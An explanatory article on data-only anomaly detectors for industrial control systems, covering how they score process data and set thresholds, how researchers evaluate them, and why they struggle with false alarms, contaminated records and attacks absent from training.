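# Anomaly detection from process data alone in industrial control systems: unseen attacks and the gap between model and plant

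## What is a data-only detector and how does it work?

Anomaly detection in an industrial control system (ICS) automatically searches a plant's measurements and commands for departures from normal operation. An ICS consists of the sensors, controllers, actuators and operator stations that run a physical process such as water treatment, power generation or oil refining. Process engineers have monitored plants statistically for decades, mostly to catch faults. Security researchers later used the same approach to detect deliberate attacks, and most of the detectors they now publish use machine learning.

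A data-only detector uses a model of the plant derived entirely from process data, meaning time-stamped sensor readings, actuator states and setpoints. A design-based detector instead checks the readings against relations that engineers take from the plant's drawings or its physics. Raman, Ahmed and Mathur (2021) call these two types data-centric and design-centric in *Machine learning for intrusion detection in industrial control systems*.

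### Control loops and attacks on them

The basic unit of an ICS is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes in its 2023 ICS security guide. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a setpoint (the target) and computes a command. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, carries out the command, the process changes, and the sensor measures the result on the next cycle. A cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes. In many plants the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that repeatedly runs the same short program. Operators monitor the process and adjust setpoints on screens, while a database called a historian stores the readings and commands.

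*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) describes a water-treatment testbed in which a PLC switches an acid pump on when the water's pH rises above 7.05 and off when it falls below 6.95. The pH responds late to the acid, so it normally swings well beyond that band. Anyone who knew only the two switching values would mistake these normal swings for a malfunction, but the recorded data include both the swings and their timing.

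An attack on a plant can break equipment, interrupt a public service or injure people, whereas an attack on an office network usually ends in lost or stolen information. For industrial control systems, NIST therefore puts human safety first and protection of the process second. Operators must often plan outages days or weeks ahead, so they may not be able to patch and reboot a machine as an office would. The equipment also commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers.

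In *Attacks Against Process Control Systems*, Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011) considered slow patching a practical nuisance and contact with the physical world the fundamental difference between control systems and other IT systems. Their example was Stuxnet, the worm discovered in 2010 that reprogrammed PLCs and altered the data passing to and from them, so that operators noticed nothing. They argued that attackers who hide their software still cannot hide the physical effect they intend, because the false data will not match the behaviour that a model of the process predicts. However, false readings reveal an attack only if they disagree with something else in the record, whether another sensor's readings, a command or earlier readings from the same sensor.

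Urbina and colleagues distinguish three places where the disagreement can start: a sensor value that differs from the physical quantity, a command that differs from what the controller should have computed, and an actuator that does not do what the controller commanded. None of these requires a suspicious message on the network. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) note in *A False Sense of Security?* that an attacker can use only messages that occur in legitimate traffic and time them so that the process drifts into an unsafe state. Signature detection, which looks for known patterns of attack, works poorly against such attacks. Industrial traffic and processes are also far more regular than office work, which makes it feasible to model normal behaviour.

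However, such a model cannot identify an attacker. Ahmed, Raman and Mathur (2020), in *Challenges in Machine Learning based approaches for Real-Time Anomaly Detection*, define a process anomaly as any case in which a plant variable goes outside its bounds or does not change over time as it should. A worn valve can cause such an anomaly as easily as an intruder can.

### From records to an alarm

In *Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), the detector uses a model F to compute an expected value for the current reading y(t) from recent data X(t). The residual r(t) is the difference between the actual reading and the expected value. A scoring rule combines the residuals so far into a single anomaly score, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

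In a hypothetical example, a tank has an inlet valve, an outlet pump and a level sensor, and the historian holds a few weeks of data from normal operation. An analyst groups the recorded minutes by the state of the valve and the pump, then averages the change in level within each group. With the inlet open and the pump off, the level rises by an average of 27.8 mm a minute. That average is a crude model of the plant, and the analyst obtained it without knowing the tank's floor area or the inlet pipe's capacity.

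Real records need rescaling before a model is fitted to them, so that a level in millimetres and a valve state of 0 or 1 share a scale. The choice of scale can matter more than the choice of model. Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning*, rescaled their test data in two ways for one of their detectors. Its F1 score (a summary of accuracy, defined below) was around 20 to 30% when they used the mean and variance of the training data, and almost 80% when they used those of the test data. The second method suits a finished recording better than a live plant, where the mean of future data is not yet known.

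Suppose that the inlet is open, the pump is off, and the reading rises by only 20 mm in a minute. The residual is 7.8 mm. A single residual of this size proves little, since sensor noise and small variations in flow leave some residual in every normal minute. The simplest scoring rule uses only the size of the latest residual, and Urbina and colleagues call this a stateless test. With a threshold of 10 mm, a stateless test would not raise an alarm at 7.8 mm, however long the shortfall went on.

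A stateful test keeps a memory. The most widely known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + |r(t)| − k), starting from S(0) = 0, with an alarm when S(t) > h.

The constant k is an allowance for ordinary noise, and h is the threshold. If k = 3 mm and h = 20 mm, each minute with a residual of 7.8 mm adds 4.8 mm to the sum, which goes 4.8, 9.6, 14.4, 19.2, 24.0. The alarm comes in the fifth minute, and the sum then restarts at zero.

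Urbina and colleagues choose the allowance k so that |r(t)| − k is negative on average during normal operation, which keeps bringing the sum back to zero. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) points out that if the allowance is too small, the sum eventually reaches the threshold h, no matter how high h is. Once k is fixed, h is chosen to meet the plant's acceptable false-alarm rate. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection; in the tank example, doubling h to 40 mm would delay the alarm to the ninth minute. A larger allowance hides larger discrepancies, because a discrepancy that never exceeds k never accumulates. A discrepancy of 3 mm a minute, for example, would amount to 180 mm of water level in an hour with the sum still at zero.

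In pH experiments, Urbina and colleagues compared a stateless test with a stateful one, which has memory, and set both thresholds to a false-alarm probability of 0.01. Both tests caught a falsified pH reading. When the acid pump kept running despite "off" commands but sent back a status of "off", only the stateful test raised an alarm. Most of the earlier work they reviewed had used stateless tests.

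A plant with dozens of sensors needs a way to combine residuals into one score. Shi and colleagues use a standard statistical distance, which subtracts the average normal residual and weights each deviation by the inverse of the residuals' normal covariance. A deviation in a normally steady sensor therefore counts for more than an equal deviation in a noisy one. Theory seldom provides a threshold for such a score. Inoue and colleagues set theirs by experiment, and a common choice is a high percentile of the scores on normal data.

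The operator of the invented tank receives a message that the level no longer fits the states of the valve and the pump. Any of a leak, a half-closed valve, a failing sensor or a falsified reading could have produced the same 7.8 mm.

### Model families

Averages by valve position are not enough for a plant with fifty interacting signals, so researchers have tried most of the available statistical and neural methods instead. The families of methods differ mainly in what they compute as the expected value.

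Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest method used for this purpose. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) dates the established procedure to the early 1990s. PCA finds a few combinations of sensor readings that account for most of the variation in the normal record. The detector splits each new set of readings into a part that these combinations reproduce and a remainder. It raises an alarm when either the first part is extreme or the squared remainder exceeds a limit taken from the normal period. If two flows that always move together suddenly stop doing so, the remainder is large, even if each flow stays within its usual range.

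One-class classifiers draw a boundary around the normal samples and count anything outside it as abnormal. They score the readings directly, without making a prediction or computing a residual. Inoue and colleagues slid a window along the record and gave each window to a one-class support vector machine, which fits a curved boundary. It tended to flag abrupt but normal changes. Isolation forests, another method of this type, split the data at random and score a sample by how few splits separate it from the rest. According to *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series* (2026), industry has long used them because they are simple and need little data.

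Forecasters predict the next reading from the preceding ones. The simplest method is autoregression, which uses a weighted sum of the last few readings. Urbina and colleagues found that linear models that also took in the control commands did better than autoregression on the sensor readings alone, which makes sense because a rising tank level is normal if the PLC has just opened the inlet. Inoue and colleagues used a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one time step to the next. Their network outputs a probability for every possible actuator position and a mean and variance for every sensor. The score is the negative logarithm of the probability of what the historian then recorded, so improbable readings receive high scores.

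An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a set of readings into a few numbers, then tries to rebuild the readings from them. After training on normal data, it rebuilds normal readings well and, its designers hope, abnormal ones badly, so the reconstruction error serves as the residual. The many variants include recurrent autoencoders and ones built on transformers, the architecture behind large language models. More elaborate variants are not always better. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Process-Complex Industrial Time Series* describes the evidence for variational autoencoders, which add a probabilistic layer, as mixed.

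Graph models first learn which sensors depend on which others, then predict each sensor's readings from those of its neighbours in the graph. GDN, one of the five detectors that Shi and colleagues examine, works this way, and FuSAGNet combines a learned graph with forecasting and reconstruction.

Later methods in this sequence are not necessarily better than earlier ones. Blakely cites work by Kravchik and Shabtai in which PCA, with suitable preprocessing and choice of sensors, reached high attack-detection rates on three public ICS datasets.

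### What goes into the training

For detecting unseen attacks, meaning kinds of attack that were not in the data used to train or tune the detector, the training data matters more than the model family.

A detector can learn from normal data alone and treat any sufficiently large departure from it as an anomaly. The literature has no settled name for this approach. Inoue and colleagues call their recurrent forecaster unsupervised, while Raman and colleagues class forecasters as semi-supervised and reserve "unsupervised" for methods such as PCA and one-class classifiers, though none of these methods trains on attacks. On the SWaT testbed, Raman and colleagues gave each flow meter and level sensor its own small forecasting network, followed by a CUSUM test. The combination detected about 99.91% of the anomalies in those components without a false alarm, but they are a well-behaved subset of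 one plant's sensors.

In supervised learning, a detector trains on both normal and attack data, with every sample labelled. Developers typically split one labelled dataset, say 80% for training and 20% for testing, so the same kinds of attack appear in both parts. Another network that Raman and colleagues describe, trained this way on SWaT data, detected more than 99.93% of known attacks with no false alarms but failed on attacks that had no counterpart in the training set. Kus and colleagues doubt whether such detectors perform anomaly detection at all. They may have learned the signatures of particular attacks and very little about the plant.

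In a third arrangement, engineers add knowledge of the plant's design to a model that otherwise learns from data. Ahmed and colleagues describe an experiment on SWaT's six stages with three configurations of autoencoders: one for the entire plant, one for each stage, and one for each of three overlapping groups of stages. To build the last two, engineers had to know which sensors belong to which stage. The autoencoders still learned every numerical relation from the records, so these two detectors fall between data-only and design-based detectors. A fully design-based detector tests invariants, which are relations, such as a tank's mass balance, that must hold whenever the plant works as designed.

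### Why operators want them

Data-only detectors are attractive largely because they take less labour to build. Inoue and colleagues observe that accurate plant models are notoriously hard to construct because control logic and complicated physics interact. The logs, by contrast, are already stored in the historian. Kus and colleagues describe the manual work as tedious and error-prone, and Raman and colleagues, who have built both kinds of detector, found the data-centric route easier and faster. Plants also have abundant normal records and hardly any recordings of attacks, which favours methods that don't need attack data.

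Training time can vary greatly between detectors. In 2017, Inoue and colleagues' recurrent network took about two weeks to train, while their one-class classifier took 30 minutes with its best settings.

Public guidance now covers anomaly detection too. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. SecurityWeek's summary of the document lists anomaly detection on PLCs among the uses of AI in plants. NIST's guide also includes systems that compare current behaviour with a baseline, some of which use machine learning to keep the baseline up to date. It warns that network monitoring tools can themselves affect the availability of the process.

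### How researchers measure detectors

Five names account for much of the published evidence:

- SWaT (Secure Water Treatment) is a small working purification plant in Singapore that produces five gallons of water a minute. Its best-known dataset covers seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks, recorded from 25 sensors and 26 actuators.
- WADI (Water Distribution) is a physical testbed for the distribution of water to consumers.
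- HAI (Hardware-in-the-loop Augmented ICS) joins physical industrial equipment to a simulation of power generation.
- BATADAL (Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms) is a competition dataset from a simulated water distribution network.
- Tennessee Eastman is a simulated chemical process.

An invented test with 10,000 normal minutes and 100 minutes under attack illustrates the measures. The detector raises an alarm in 80 of the attack minutes and 50 of the normal ones.

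| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (also recall or true positive rate) | attack minutes with an alarm, divided by all attack minutes | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | normal minutes with an alarm, divided by all normal minutes | 50 / 10,000 = 0.5% |
| Precision | attack minutes with an alarm, divided by all minutes with an alarm | 80 / 130 = 62% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and detection rate | 0.70 |

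All four depend on the threshold, but the area under the curve (AUC) does not. Shi and colleagues define the AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen attack sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal sample, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. An operator has to pick one threshold, and the AUC does not directly indicate how the detector will perform there.

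A detection rate also depends on whether it counts log entries or whole attacks. Inoue and colleagues counted log entries, and by that measure a detector that raises an alarm halfway through an attack has missed half of it. They contrast their figures with earlier work on SWaT by Goh and colleagues, who counted whole attacks and reported detecting nine out of ten, with four false positives. The two kinds of figure are not comparable, and counting whole attacks usually gives a higher rate.

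The phrase "false alarms" is similarly ambiguous, because a percentage can refer to the share of alarms that are false or the share of normal data that triggers an alarm. Raman and colleagues report 56.32% false alarms for a one-class support vector machine on SWaT. This is a share of the alarms, so precision was about 44%, and the false-positive rate may have been far lower. In the invented test above, 38% of the alarms are false, although only one normal minute in 200 triggers an alarm.

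## What can records of normal operation prove about a detector?

Records of normal operation can show how often a detector will raise a false alarm, as long as the plant keeps behaving as it did during the recording. They cannot show how often it will catch an attack, because that depends on how the detector scores readings made under attack, which the records of most plants lack.

### What a threshold guarantees

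To get a false-positive rate of α, an engineer sets aside part of the normal record before training, scores it with the finished detector, and puts the threshold h at the (1 − α) quantile of those scores. With 10,000 held-out scores and α = 0.1%, ten scores lie above h. Let P be the distribution of normal readings, Q the distribution of readings under attack, and s(x) the anomaly score of a reading x. Then:

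false-positive rate = probability that s(x) > h when x comes from P (about α)

detection rate = probability that s(x) > h when x comes from Q

The engineer chose h using samples of P and none of Q, so the detection rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

Conformal prediction, a statistical method for calibrating thresholds, turns the approximate rate into a strict bound. Each new reading gets a p-value, which is the share of scores, including its own, that are at least as high as its own. With 999 held-out scores, a new normal reading is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking highest. A rule that raises an alarm when the p-value is 0.001 or less therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that this guarantee is largely independent of the scoring model. A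 detector that gave every reading a random score, regardless of the plant's state, would also satisfy it, but would flag only 0.1% of attack readings.

An experiment on SWaT shows that the bound implies little about detection. Koistinen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network*, trained the same type of graph model on three kinds of record from the same eleven days and calibrated each to a false-positive rate of 0.001. All three stayed within that rate. Of 41 attacks (other descriptions of this recording count 36), the model trained on sensor and actuator readings detected 20, the one trained on network traffic with message contents detected 22, and the one trained only on traffic summaries detected nine. Those nine detections were probably luck, since the alarms consistently pointed to the wrong PLCs. A model trained and calibrated on sensor data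 from 2017 kept its false-positive rate on recordings from 2019 but no longer detected attacks effectively.

The bound holds only if the calibration scores come from held-out data, because a model fits the readings it trained on more closely than new ones. A threshold set from training scores therefore tends to be too low and to cause more false alarms than planned. Blakely set thresholds on training data and did not measure the resulting bias, which probably differs between large neural networks and simpler methods.

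Future normal readings must also be exchangeable with the held-out ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Plant data never quite meet this condition, because each reading resembles the one before it. A week of readings at 30-second intervals contains 20,160 samples, but only 168 cycles of a tank that fills and empties once an hour. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a study of two-armed robots, calibrates on whole runs instead of single moments, but notes that the guarantee still does not strictly hold in use, because hardware wears and sensors drift.

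The length of the record is also a limit. A conformal threshold for a rate of α needs at least 1/α − 1 held-out scores, because with fewer, even the highest rank is not extreme enough. Koistinen and colleagues could not enforce a rate below 0.001 with a six-day baseline. At their ten-second interval, a rate of one in a million would require about 116 days of held-out normal data, in addition to the training data.

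### Why rare readings are not always suspicious

Most data-only detectors raise an alarm when a reading is improbable under normal operation. This seems natural, but it contains an assumption about attacks.

Suppose an engineer knew the density of readings both in normal operation, p(x), and under attack, q(x). A theorem that Neyman and Pearson published in 1933 shows that, among all tests with the same false-positive rate, the one with the highest detection rate raises an alarm when the ratio q(x)/p(x) is large. A data-only detector can estimate only p(x). Raising an alarm wherever p(x) is small amounts to treating q(x) as constant, as if an attack were equally likely to produce any reading in the range.

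Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) made this assumption explicit in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*. They described "anomalies are not concentrated" as one of the most common definitions in the field, and noted that concentration has meaning only relative to a reference distribution. Many popular methods, including nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly use a uniform one. They also proved that finding the low-density regions is equivalent to learning to separate the normal record from artificial points drawn from the reference distribution. A detector's error is then a weighted sum of the share of normal readings it flags and the share of reference points it accepts. An analyst can estimate the first share from held-out records. The second depends on the reference distribution the analyst chose, so it measures missed attacks only if real attacks look like that distribution.

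Attackers have no reason to spread their readings evenly. In a replay attack, they replace the live readings with an earlier stretch of normal ones, so q(x) is almost the same as p(x) and the ratio is close to 1 everywhere. Blakely simulated replay on records from a sodium test loop and from a simulated chemical process. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best detector in each of four families had a per-sample detection rate of 0.00 on both datasets.

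A better score would not remove the problem. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that for essentially any test, even one that uses the exact normal distribution, there are alternative distributions that it detects no more often than it raises false alarms. The proof builds a distribution that differs from the normal one but produces the same distribution of scores. For example, suppose a tank's level takes four values equally often, and the detector scores each reading by its probability. An attacker who freezes the reading at one of these values changes the distribution, but every score stays the same. A detector that also checked changes over time would catch the frozen reading but miss other manipulations. The theorem covers tests on one sample at a time, although a sample can be a whole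 window of readings.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that when attack and normal readings overlap, an inaccurate model of normal operation can detect a particular attack better than a perfect model can. The inaccurate model's errors may happen to bring its score closer to the likelihood ratio used in the Neyman-Pearson test. So a lower prediction error on held-out normal data is not evidence of better detection.

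The choice of variables also matters. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the rule for changing variables. If z = f(x) is an invertible transformation, the density of z equals the density of x divided by the size of the derivative of f, so stretching part of a scale lowers the density there.

Some flow meters measure a pressure drop proportional to the square of the flow, so a historian might store either quantity. Suppose the historian stores the flow, and the density of normal readings is 0.05 at a flow of 1 and 0.10 at a flow of 8. If it stores the square of the flow instead, the density at each point is divided by twice the flow, giving 0.025 at a flow of 1 and about 0.006 at a flow of 8. A density threshold between the two values would flag the flow of 1 in the first case and the flow of 8 in the second, although the plant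 is the same and the records contain the same information. Changing from millimetres to metres would not change which reading is rarer, because it multiplies every density by the same factor.

Le Lan and Dinh proved that a suitable transformation of the readings can rank them by density in almost any order. A ratio of two densities avoids this problem because the transformation multiplies both by the same factor, which cancels. But the ratio requires an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed, which normal records cannot supply.

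The two papers disagree about a well-known failure in image recognition, where models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assign higher density to pictures of house numbers than to more photographs of that kind. Zhang and colleagues blame estimation error, arguing that a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero. Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is positive everywhere, and conclude that a perfect model would still have the problem. Both situations can occur in a plant. A better model of normal operation helps if an attack makes a tank overflow and the sensor reports a level never seen before, but it may not help if the attacker falsifies the level to a value within its usual range.

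### How many alarms an operator would see

The number of false alarms a detector raises each day depends on its false-positive rate and how many decisions it makes. Blakely's detectors mostly decide once every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A false-positive rate of 1% therefore produces about 29 false alarms a day, and 0.1% produces about three. Blakely chose 0.1% as the main false-alarm budget but left each site to decide what its control room can tolerate.

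The interval between scores can change these numbers considerably. At the same 0.1%, Koistinen and colleagues' ten-second windows would give nearly nine false alarms a day. One of Blakely's neural detectors produces about one score for every 20 from a detector that scores each sample, which gives roughly one false alarm a week. Blakely therefore treats the budget as a limit on the false-alarm rate, not a count of interruptions.

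Few of these alarms would be real. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) mainly argues that the false-alarm rate limits an intrusion detector's performance, because intrusions are so rare compared with normal events. The table below assumes one decision every 30 seconds and one attack a year, which the detector catches with a single alarm.

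| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29 | 10,512 | 1 in about 10,500 |
| 0.1% | 2.9 | 1,051 | 1 in about 1,050 |
| 0.01% | 0.29 | 105 | 1 in about 106 |
| 1.9 in a million | 0.005 | 2 | 1 in 3 |

Improving the detection rate hardly affects the last column. If the detector at 0.1% caught 80% of attacks instead of all of them, there would be 0.8 real alarms a year instead of one, among the same 1,051 false ones. Reducing the false-positive rate tenfold makes an alarm about ten times as likely to be real. A long attack can raise many alarms, and false alarms often come in bursts, so an operator would count episodes rather than individual alarms. That changes the figures, but the episodes from a rare attack would still be mixed with false ones from a year of ordinary operation.

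The last row of the table corresponds to a target that Ahmed and colleagues proposed for a city-scale plant or power grid: a detection rate of at least 99% and fewer than one false alarm in six months. They acknowledge that no widely accepted figures exist. A detector that makes a decision every 30 seconds makes about 525,600 in six months, so the target requires a false-positive rate below about 1.9 in a million. Koistinen and colleagues estimate that the rate they could enforce is about three orders of magnitude higher than such a target allows.

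An operator would need about 18 months without a false alarm to show, with 95% confidence, that the detector meets the target. If the true rate is p and decisions are independent, the chance of no false alarm in n decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the target rate, that chance drops below 5% when n reaches about 3/p, or 1.58 million decisions. A single false alarm would extend the trial to about 28 months. Consecutive readings are not independent, so a real trial would have to run even longer. The plant's normal behaviour would also have to stay the same throughout.

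Normal records can eventually provide this evidence, but no number of them can establish the 99% detection rate. Establishing it with 95% confidence would take 299 detections in 299 independent attacks, all representative of the attacks the plant will face. A detector that caught all 36 attacks in the best-known SWaT recording would have demonstrated a rate of only about 92% at the same confidence, and only for attacks like those 36.

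### When the record already contains an attack

All of this assumes that the "normal" record really is normal. It could contain an undetected intrusion, or a known attack included through a clerical error. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, list missing labels, misaligned event times and carelessly merged exports among the ways this can happen.

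They tested the consequences on SWaT with eleven detectors that train only on supposedly normal data. In one set of runs they added randomly chosen attack samples to the training data, and in another they added the attack samples closest to the average normal state. In a third they instead added random noise to some of the normal samples. The added or altered samples amounted to 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the clean training set. They ran each combination with three random seeds, which gave 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones, and always tested on uncontaminated data.

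Adding noise had little effect at the one strength tested. Adding attack samples did much more damage, as results for seven of the detectors show.

| Detector | F1 with clean training data | Attack samples missed with clean training data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent autoencoder | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
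| Nearest neighbours | 0.848 | 23% | 0.648 |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |

With only 1% random attack samples in the training data, the recurrent autoencoder's F1 fell from 0.881 to about 0.440 and that of nearest neighbours from 0.848 to about 0.335. The nearest-neighbour detector scores a reading by its distance to the fifth-closest training sample, and the local outlier factor compares how densely packed the samples are around the reading and around its neighbours. A few attack samples in the training data are enough to give a later attack close neighbours and make it look normal. PCA's combinations of sensors reflect the entire training set, so a few odd samples barely change them. PCA and the isolation forest were more stable, but they missed more attack samples even before the training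 data was contaminated.

The experiment probably exaggerates part of the danger. For most of the detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the samples at random, so moments from the same attack could be in both the contaminated training data and the test data. The results therefore mainly show what happens when an attack hidden in the record is repeated. They are weaker evidence that one hidden attack would conceal a different one. All the runs also used data from a single plant, and most of the detectors had little tuning.

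The experiment is also optimistic because Ozbek and colleagues chose each threshold on a clean, labelled validation set that included attacks, which a plant with only normal records does not have. If attack samples also get into the held-out data used to set the threshold, the harm can be greater. Suppose 50 of 10,000 held-out samples come from an unnoticed attack and receive the 50 highest scores. A threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1% leaves only ten scores above it, so 40 of the 50 attack samples count as normal, even though the model ranked them all correctly. The detector would then raise hardly any false alarms, and an operator looking only at the alarm log would think it was working well.

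Records of normal operation cannot rule out an unnoticed attack or fault, because the label "normal" means only that people or systems noticed nothing wrong at the time. Confidence that a record is clean has to come from other evidence, such as equipment inspections or checks that the PLCs were running the intended program.

### Why an alarm does not identify its cause

Even a correct alarm shows only that the plant has departed from its recorded behaviour. Ahmed and colleagues want a detector to report both faults and attacks, because either can endanger the process. They also recommend designing detectors that can tell the two apart, which they consider an unsolved challenge. Faults and attacks call for quite different responses, since a faulty sensor needs a technician, while a falsified reading may mean that an attacker controls part of the plant.

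Telling an attack from a fault requires another ratio, the density of the readings under attack divided by their density under a fault. That ratio must then be multiplied by how common attacks are relative to faults. A record of normal operation contains neither quantity. If a seized valve and a falsified command produce exactly the same readings, the density ratio is 1, and only the relative frequency of attacks and faults can indicate which is more likely. Suppose a plant has twelve faults and one attack a year, and its detector catches all of them while just meeting the six-month target for false alarms. Its operators would see about 15 alarms a year, of which twelve would be faults, about two would be false and one would be the attack.

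An attacker can also imitate a fault. Two of Blakely's nine simulated attacks look like an ageing sensor. One combines slow drift with occasional dropouts, and the other gradually makes a sensor less precise. On the sodium loop, the best classical detector flagged every sample of both attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The experiment contained no real sensor faults, so it does not show whether the detector would have scored a worn sensor differently.

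The location of an alarm sometimes helps to find its source. In Koistinen and colleagues' experiment, 15 of the 20 alarms from sensor and actuator data pointed to the attacked device or one that the attack directly affected. But when an attack targeted a pressure sensor in the filtration stage, the alarm appeared at a flow meter three stages further on. Ahmed and colleagues suggest giving each sensor its own model to narrow down the source, but this could miss a coordinated attack on several sensors. An operator who needs to know the cause must look beyond the process data, for instance at maintenance records, the network logs or the valve itself.

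## Do detectors recognise attacks they were never shown?

Detectors trained on examples of attacks mostly miss new kinds of attack, unless these resemble an example. Detectors trained only on normal operation can catch a new attack if it disturbs the readings enough, but they tend to raise more false alarms. Researchers have often tuned these detectors on the same attacks used to test them, so published results can overstate how well they would work in a plant.

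### Why recorded attacks are scarce

Only a few publicly known attacks have physically affected a plant, and each was tailored to its target. Stuxnet changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. In 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers in Ukraine's power grid, and in 2017 malware called Triton interfered with the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Training a detector on recordings of all three would do little to help it recognise attacks on a water treatment plant. Other attacks may have gone unnoticed. Raman and colleagues cite Stuxnet and the Ukrainian attack as evidence that targeted attacks can stay undetected for a long time.

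Intrusions into industrial companies are common, but most produce no useful process data. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites 119 ransomware groups active against industrial organisations in 2025, up from 80 the year before. Ransomware typically locks computers, which gives a detector no examples of falsified level readings or misused pumps.

Operators could stage attacks on their own plants, but Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues (2024) warn in *Deployment Challenges of Industrial Intrusion Detection Systems* that this could disrupt or damage the plants. Records from another plant are a poor substitute, since even the highest acceptable level of a water tank differs from site to site. Nijsse and colleagues study a possible compromise in which several plants train a shared detector without exchanging their records. However, an attacker who controls one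 participant can train the shared detector to treat an attack as normal.

Most of the available attack examples come from testbeds, and they cover only a small part of what an attacker could do. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) describes a method for generating attack patterns that researchers can use to test detectors. However, Raman and colleagues consider it infeasible to generate and test examples for most combinations of components.

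Attackers also change their methods. On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned of an active threat to Siemens S7 PLCs. Their advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), describes attackers who use AI to write scripts that exploit known weaknesses and pass for ordinary monitoring tools. According to the agencies, AI greatly reduces the skill and time this takes and helps attackers adapt to defences. The agencies believe the attackers are studying their targets to prepare for later disruption, and report no physical effect so far. The warning followed others about Iranian hackers. It also followed reports, noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), that suspected Iranian state-backed hackers had targeted water systems in several US states.

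A detector that uses only process data would probably miss this preparatory stage, because reading a PLC's memory does not affect the process. The agencies tell operators to look for signs on the network and on workstations, such as connections from unfamiliar machines or PLC changes made without a work order. However, a new script need not have a new effect on the process. An overflowing tank produces much the same level readings however the intruder reached the PLC. For a process-data detector, an unseen attack is therefore a new pattern in the readings, whether or not the malware is new.

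### Leaving an attack out of the training data

Kus and colleagues left some attacks out of the training data to test whether detectors would recognise them. They used a recording from a laboratory gas pipeline with one pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. The recording contains 274,628 network packets, which carry the readings and commands. About 22% of the packets belong to attacks, which are divided into 35 types in seven categories.

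Kus and colleagues chose three published detectors whose code was public and whose results other researchers had reproduced. They were a random forest (which combines many decision trees), a support vector machine, and a recurrent neural network that reads a sequence in both directions. All three train on both normal and attack packets. The researchers divided the recording into five parts and tested on each part in turn after training on the other four. In each run, they also moved every example of one attack category, or one attack type, from the training data to the test data.

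The table shows what happened when they left out a whole category. Detection rates are shares of attack packets.

| Category left out | Attack types | Detection rate without training on it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple false readings | 4 | down 16 to 52 percentage points |
| Complex false readings | 7 | 55.8% (random forest), 39.6% (support vector machine) |
| Commands that change a device's state | 5 | 6.3% (neural network), down from 90.3% |
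| Commands that change parameters, such as setpoints | 12 | 2.2% (random forest), down from 97.8% |
| Commands with abnormal function codes | 3 | 100% (random forest), 99.9% (neural network), 54.1% (support vector machine) |
| Denial of service | 1 | below 30% (random forest and neural network) |
| Reconnaissance | 3 | 28.4% (support vector machine) |

Kus and colleagues give the worst detection rates as 3.2% to 14.7% for some types of attack, although the random forest's rate for parameter commands was lower, at 2.2%. Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, barely changed in any of these runs, so a developer who watched only precision would not have noticed the low detection rates.

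Two of the detectors still caught almost all the attacks in only one category, which used function codes that never occur in the pipeline's normal traffic. Function codes tell a device what operation to perform. This result is less encouraging for data-only detectors, because a historian does not normally store those codes. False readings and false commands are the categories that matter most for process data.

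One attack was hard to recognise when it was missing from training because most of its false readings were plausible. The dataset's documentation describes it and two other simple attacks in the same way, as random values for the pressure, yet all three detectors did much worse on this one when they hadn't been trained on it. Kus and colleagues inspected the packets and found that it mostly sent values such as 7.52, while the other two sent values far outside the normal range, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹.

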